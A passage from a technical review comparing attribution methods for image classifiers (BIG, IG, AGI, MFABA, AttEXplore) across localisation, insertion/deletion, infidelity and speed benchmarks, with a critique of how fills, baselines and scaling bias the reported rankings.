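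- Overlap is the number of pixels that lie inside the box and have positive scores, divided by the number that meet at least one of these conditions.
- Energy is the share of the total positive score that falls inside the box.
- Positive share is the positive score inside the box divided by the total absolute score inside the box.
- Concentration is higher when the scores inside the box lie close to their centre of mass.

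Higher is better for all four measures. Each cell gives the result for the standard ResNet50, then for the network trained with an L2 radius of 3.0. The smoothed gradient averages the plain gradient over noisy copies of the input.

| Method | Overlap | Energy | Positive share | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 3.92 / 4.10 |
| Boundary-based Saliency Map | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 3.88 / 4.12 |
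| Smoothed gradient | 0.34 / 0.34 | 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 4.06 / 4.23 |
| IG | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.65 | 3.97 / 4.37 |
| AGI | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.88 | 4.01 / 4.32 |
| BIG | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 4.35 / 5.03 |

BIG has the best or joint best result in every column except energy on the standard network, where the smoothed gradient is ahead by 0.01. Its most striking lead is in positive share, but this measure ignores where the scores fall, so a map that gave every pixel the same positive score would get a perfect 1. BIG's scores tend to be positive, so it would do well on this measure even if its map were uninformative. Wang and colleagues suggest that the choice of reference point may partly explain the high positive share and concentration of BIG and AGI.

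A map also tends to get a higher overlap when more of its scores are positive. Suppose the box covers half the image. A map of random scores, half of them negative, would get about 0.33 for overlap, 0.50 for energy and 0.50 for positive share. The plain gradient's results on the standard network are almost the same. A map of equal positive scores would get 0.50, 0.50 and 1, which beats BIG on overlap and positive share. Wang and colleagues do not report the average size of the boxes, but the gradient's energy of 0.47 suggests that they cover close to half the image on average.

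Energy is the fairest of these measures to methods that produce negative scores, because it leaves those scores out. On the standard network, BIG scores only slightly higher than IG, at 0.54 compared with 0.50. The gap is wider on the robust network, where BIG scores 0.74 and IG scores 0.65, which is further evidence against the paper's claim that robust training makes plain IG "effectively identical" to BIG.

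The Boundary-based Saliency Map does no better than the plain gradient, so these measures show no benefit from using the boundary's normal. Wang and colleagues conclude that one piece of the boundary is not enough and that BIG succeeds by including more. Another possible explanation is that BIG multiplies its average gradient by the displacement, while the saliency map does not. Multiplying the saliency map by the same displacement would test this, but the paper reports no such result.

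Wang and colleagues found many boxes that missed relevant objects or took in too much background. A classifier can also rely on the background. The 2024 survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues cites a well-known example in which a model used snow to distinguish wolves from huskies. A correct heat map for that model would highlight the snow and score poorly on energy and overlap.

### Insertion and deletion

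The deletion test replaces pixels with a fill, such as black or a blurred version of the image, starting with the pixels the method scores highest. It averages the classifier's confidence as pixels are replaced, so a low average means confidence fell early. The insertion test starts with only the fill and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high average means confidence rose early. Neither test needs a bounding box, and both depend only on how a method ranks the pixels.

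In the MFABA paper, Zhu and colleagues report these insertion and deletion scores, in that order:

| Method | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.2792 / 0.0445 | 0.1441 / 0.0387 | 0.1018 / 0.0297 |
| IG | 0.3215 / 0.0445 | 0.1467 / 0.0302 | 0.0973 / 0.0249 |
| BIG | 0.4840 / 0.0557 | 0.2911 / 0.0485 | 0.2274 / 0.0390 |
| AGI | 0.4629 / 0.0590 | 0.3695 / 0.0383 | 0.2910 / 0.0320 |
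| MFABA, smooth steps | 0.5368 / 0.0640 | 0.3211 / 0.0574 | 0.2808 / 0.0424 |
| MFABA, sharp steps | 0.5407 / 0.0627 | 0.3237 / 0.0566 | 0.2856 / 0.0410 |

On insertion, BIG beats AGI on Inception-v3 and loses to it on the other two networks. MFABA beats BIG on all three but beats AGI only on Inception-v3. The ranking is almost reversed on deletion, where lower scores are better. IG has the lowest or joint lowest score on every network, and both versions of MFABA have the highest.

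Zhu and colleagues also use the accuracy information curve, which tracks classification accuracy as more of the image's information is restored. MFABA has the largest area under this curve on all three networks, but the methods are close together. On ResNet-50 the areas range only from 0.471 to 0.486, and IG (0.482) is slightly ahead of AGI (0.477) and BIG (0.476). By contrast, BIG's score on the insertion test with the same network is almost twice IG's.

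### The same methods in other papers

Later papers from the same research group repeat many of these comparisons on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table lists the insertion scores for Inception-v3, along with those that Pan and colleagues published for AGI in 2021.

| Method | AGI paper | MFABA paper | AttEXplore paper | AttEXplore++ paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.537 | 0.279 | 0.397 | 0.198 |
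| IG | 0.294 | 0.322 | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| BIG | – | 0.484 | 0.356 | 0.357 |
| AGI | 0.561 | 0.463 | 0.424 | 0.423 |
| MFABA | – | 0.541 | – | 0.396 |
| AttEXplore | – | – | 0.473 | 0.461 |

The plain gradient's score varies by a factor of 2.7. BIG beats the plain gradient by a wide margin in the MFABA paper, loses to it in the AttEXplore paper, and beats it again in the AttEXplore++ paper. MFABA's lead over AGI also disappears when the authors retest it. Differences in the images, the fill or the settings could contribute to these changes.

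The treatment of signs is another likely cause. Ranking pixels by the absolute value of the gradient puts steep negative slopes near the top, while ranking by the signed gradient puts them last. If one paper used absolute values and another did not, their results for the plain gradient would effectively come from two different methods.

This may also explain why MFABA's scores on the three networks in the AttEXplore++ paper (0.396, 0.258 and 0.215) are so close to the plain gradient's in the AttEXplore paper (0.397, 0.256 and 0.209). MFABA's smooth version multiplies each slope by a step of the same sign. After a short search, its attributions are therefore almost proportional to the absolute gradient at the input, so the search path would add very little.

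The AttEXplore paper also includes Grad-CAM, which finds the image regions that activate a network's last convolutional layer and produces a coarse, blob-like map. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM's insertion score is 0.317, almost equal to AttEXplore's 0.319 and well above AGI's 0.259 and BIG's 0.176. Its deletion score of 0.084 is much worse than the other three methods' scores. Such maps probably score well on insertion because restoring a connected patch produces something recognisable, while restoring the same number of scattered pixels does not. A smoother map could therefore raise a method's insertion score even if its pixel scores were no more accurate.

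### What the fill changes

A linear model shows exactly how the fill affects the ranking of methods. If feature $i$ has weight $w_i$ and the test replaces its value $x_i$ with a fill value $v_i$, the output falls by

$$w_i\,(x_i - v_i)$$

To get the best deletion score, a method must rank the features by their IG attribution with the fill as the baseline. The same ranking also gives the best insertion score.

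For the earlier margin $3x_1 + 4x_2$ at the input $(3, 1)$, zero-baseline IG ranks the first feature higher and BIG ranks the second higher. The table shows the margin after each deletion.

| Fill | IG's order | BIG's order |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 13, 4, 0 | 13, 9, 0 |
| $(1.44, -1.08)$, BIG's baseline | 13, 8.32, 0 | 13, 4.68, 0 |

IG scores better when the fill is zero, and BIG scores better when the fill is BIG's own baseline. The choice of fill determines both results, so neither is evidence about the classifier. If the tests in the MFABA paper used a black fill, that may also explain IG's good deletion scores there.

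Picard and colleagues proved much the same for linear models, but their result for uniform noise, which favours plain gradients, has a sign error. The noise is drawn between 0 and 1, so it adds 0.5 on average and raises the output for features with positive weights. In the example, the gradient's order raises the average margin from 13 to 15 and then 16.5, while the reverse order raises it from 13 to 14.5 and then 16.5, so the gradient's order is worse. The gradient's order would be best if the noise lowered the features.

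Their experiments do not depend on that proof. They ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion score, using a ResNet50 and over 2,000 ImageNet images, and repeated the ranking with different fills. The fills included noise, single colours, local averages, shuffled pixels, and images that kept only part of the frequency spectrum. The ranking changed greatly with the fill, and it was similarly unstable for a vision transformer.

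Insertion rankings were much more stable. Zhu and colleagues prefer insertion because of the adversarial effects that led Pan and colleagues to discount deletion scores. But Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score accumulates while the image is still unlike the training data, as measured by the distance, in the network's internal features, to the nearest training image. Most of the deletion score came from images much closer to the training data. Insertion may therefore rank methods consistently because it keeps measuring how quickly a method's top pixels turn an abnormal image into one the network can handle.

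DiffID takes the difference between the two scores, but this does not remove the problem. Picard and colleagues computed this difference for 12 methods with 10 fills, and the rankings still varied.

Networks respond even to fills that look empty to people. Given images made entirely of fill, the network confidently predicted a class for most of the fills tested. Filling the gap with realistic scenery from a generative model can put back the evidence that the classifier uses. In the husky example, the generator would replace snow with more snow.

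Picard and colleagues propose a fill made by optimising an image until the activations in the network's penultimate layer are close to zero. It removed information more effectively than other fills and stayed closer to the training data. Scores are harder to compare between networks because each network has a different fill, but methods tested on the same network would all use the same one. The papers that compare BIG with AGI and MFABA have not used this fill.

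### Predicting the effect of changes

The infidelity test checks whether the attributions predict how the output responds to a random change $\delta$ in the image. It averages the squared error over many such changes:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_i a_i\,\delta_i - \big(F(x) - F(x - \delta)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $a_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, and lower is better. In the AttEXplore paper, Zhu and colleagues report:

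| Method | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttEXplore | 3.728 | 0.671 | 0.600 |
| BIG | 3.928 | 0.708 | 0.498 |
| AGI | 3.839 | 1.003 | 0.880 |
| Plain gradient | 4.078 | 0.696 | 0.499 |
| Guided IG | 37.67 | 39.66 | 47.99 |
| IG | 66.51 | 85.83 | 124.47 |

AttEXplore is reported to be the most faithful method, but BIG and the plain gradient beat it on VGG-16. The very large gap between IG and BIG also needs careful interpretation, because the infidelity test depends on the size of the scores as well as their pattern. Attributions of zero for every pixel would predict no change in the output, so their infidelity would equal the average squared change.

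If that average were 4, a map of zeros would score 4 and roughly match the first four methods on Inception-v3. Dividing IG's scores by a large enough number would lower its infidelity to the same level without changing the heat map. The AttEXplore paper does not mention rescaling the scores before the test. BIG's infidelity may therefore be low only because its scores are small, which would not be surprising with a baseline so close to the input.

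### Speed

Zhu and colleagues measured how many images each method could explain per second, using batches of images on one graphics card. These results are from the MFABA paper:

| Method | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, EfficientNet | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG | 0.37 | 0.32 | 1.35 |
| AGI | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| IG | 6.76 | 10.42 | 24.64 |
| MFABA | 51.58 | 39.97 | 136.96 |

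MFABA is about 139 times as fast as BIG on ImageNet with ResNet-50, largely because its search is much shorter. But BIG takes only about 2.7 seconds to explain an image, so the difference matters mainly for large collections.

The exact ratios also reflect how well each program uses the graphics card. AGI took twice as long per image on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, although CIFAR-10 images have about a fiftieth as many pixels. In the AttEXplore paper, AttEXplore explained 47.3 images per second and IG 19.7. At 200 gradients per image, AttEXplore would have computed about 9,500 gradients per second. IG would have needed about 480 points per image to match that rate, far more than most people use. The two programs probably batched their work differently, or AttEXplore was timed with fewer copies.

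### Baseline or path?

Testing whether a curved path helps requires keeping the baseline fixed and changing only the path. Most of the comparisons above change both. AGI also sums the results of many searches, which can have a large effect by itself. In AGI's original tests on InceptionV3, going from 1 rival class to 20 raised the insertion score by 0.153, more than twice AGI's lead over BIG on that network in the AttEXplore paper.

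Some rows of the tables come closer to a controlled comparison. BIG uses a straight path like IG but a different baseline, while Guided IG normally uses the same black baseline as IG but a different path. The next table gives insertion and deletion scores for these methods. The MaxViT-T results are from the AttEXplore++ paper, and the rest are from the AttEXplore paper. ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-T are vision transformers.

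| Network | IG | Guided IG: new path | BIG: new baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.227 / 0.028 | 0.258 / 0.024 | 0.356 / 0.038 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.114 / 0.025 | 0.131 / 0.018 | 0.227 / 0.042 |
| VGG-16 | 0.070 / 0.017 | 0.086 / 0.014 | 0.176 / 0.030 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.346 / 0.051 | 0.335 / 0.046 | 0.422 / 0.093 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.530 / 0.172 | 0.542 / 0.117 | 0.527 / 0.176 |

On the three convolutional networks, the boundary baseline raises the insertion score four to seven times as much as the new path does. But it worsens the deletion score on every network, whereas the new path improves it. On MaxViT-T, the boundary baseline improves neither score.

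These comparisons are not perfectly controlled either. In Wang and colleagues' tests, both IG and BIG used 20 points, but IG's path from a black image is hundreds of times longer than BIG's. Twenty points is the minimum that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended for IG, so numerical error may account for part of BIG's advantage. Guided IG made only small gains on insertion, but it is just one curved path, and another might do better.

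The results also concern a path that starts from a black image. None of these papers numerically compares a straight line with a curve for a path that starts from the nearest boundary point. The straightened versions of AGI and MFABA came only with example heat maps. The closest comparison with scores is Zhuo and Ge's wafer-map experiment, where the curved path improved the insertion score but hardly changed how well the attributions matched the defects. IG2's baseline lies well beyond the boundary, so a curve can differ from the straight line much more there than in BIG.

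The missing experiment would be simple to run because MFABA's search already records its path. One could integrate the same class score along that path and along the straight line between its ends, using enough points that both sums nearly satisfy completeness. Any remaining difference in the attributions would come from the path alone. Repeating the insertion and deletion tests with several fills would then show whether the difference consistently favours one path.

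### Who ran the tests, and on what data

All the comparisons that include BIG come from researchers presenting their own methods. The MFABA, AttEXplore and AttEXplore++ papers also share several authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Their tables give no margins of error, and many of the differences are small.

Zhu and colleagues inaccurately report that AttEXplore++ is superior on all five networks they tested. On MaxViT-T, the smoothed gradient has a better insertion score (0.643 compared with 0.637) and a much better deletion score (0.112 compared with 0.175). The smoothed gradient needs no baseline, boundary search or integration path. On ViT-B/16, it has the best deletion score of any method (0.035), and its insertion score of 0.428 is slightly above AGI's 0.425 and BIG's 0.422.

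All these tests use image classifiers whose designs date from before 2025. In the MFABA paper, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only conventional image datasets. The results may not carry over to tables of data or to text, where a point between two word embeddings usually doesn't correspond to any word. Anyone testing BIG on tables would first have to decide how to scale the columns, because BIG's ranking depends on their units.
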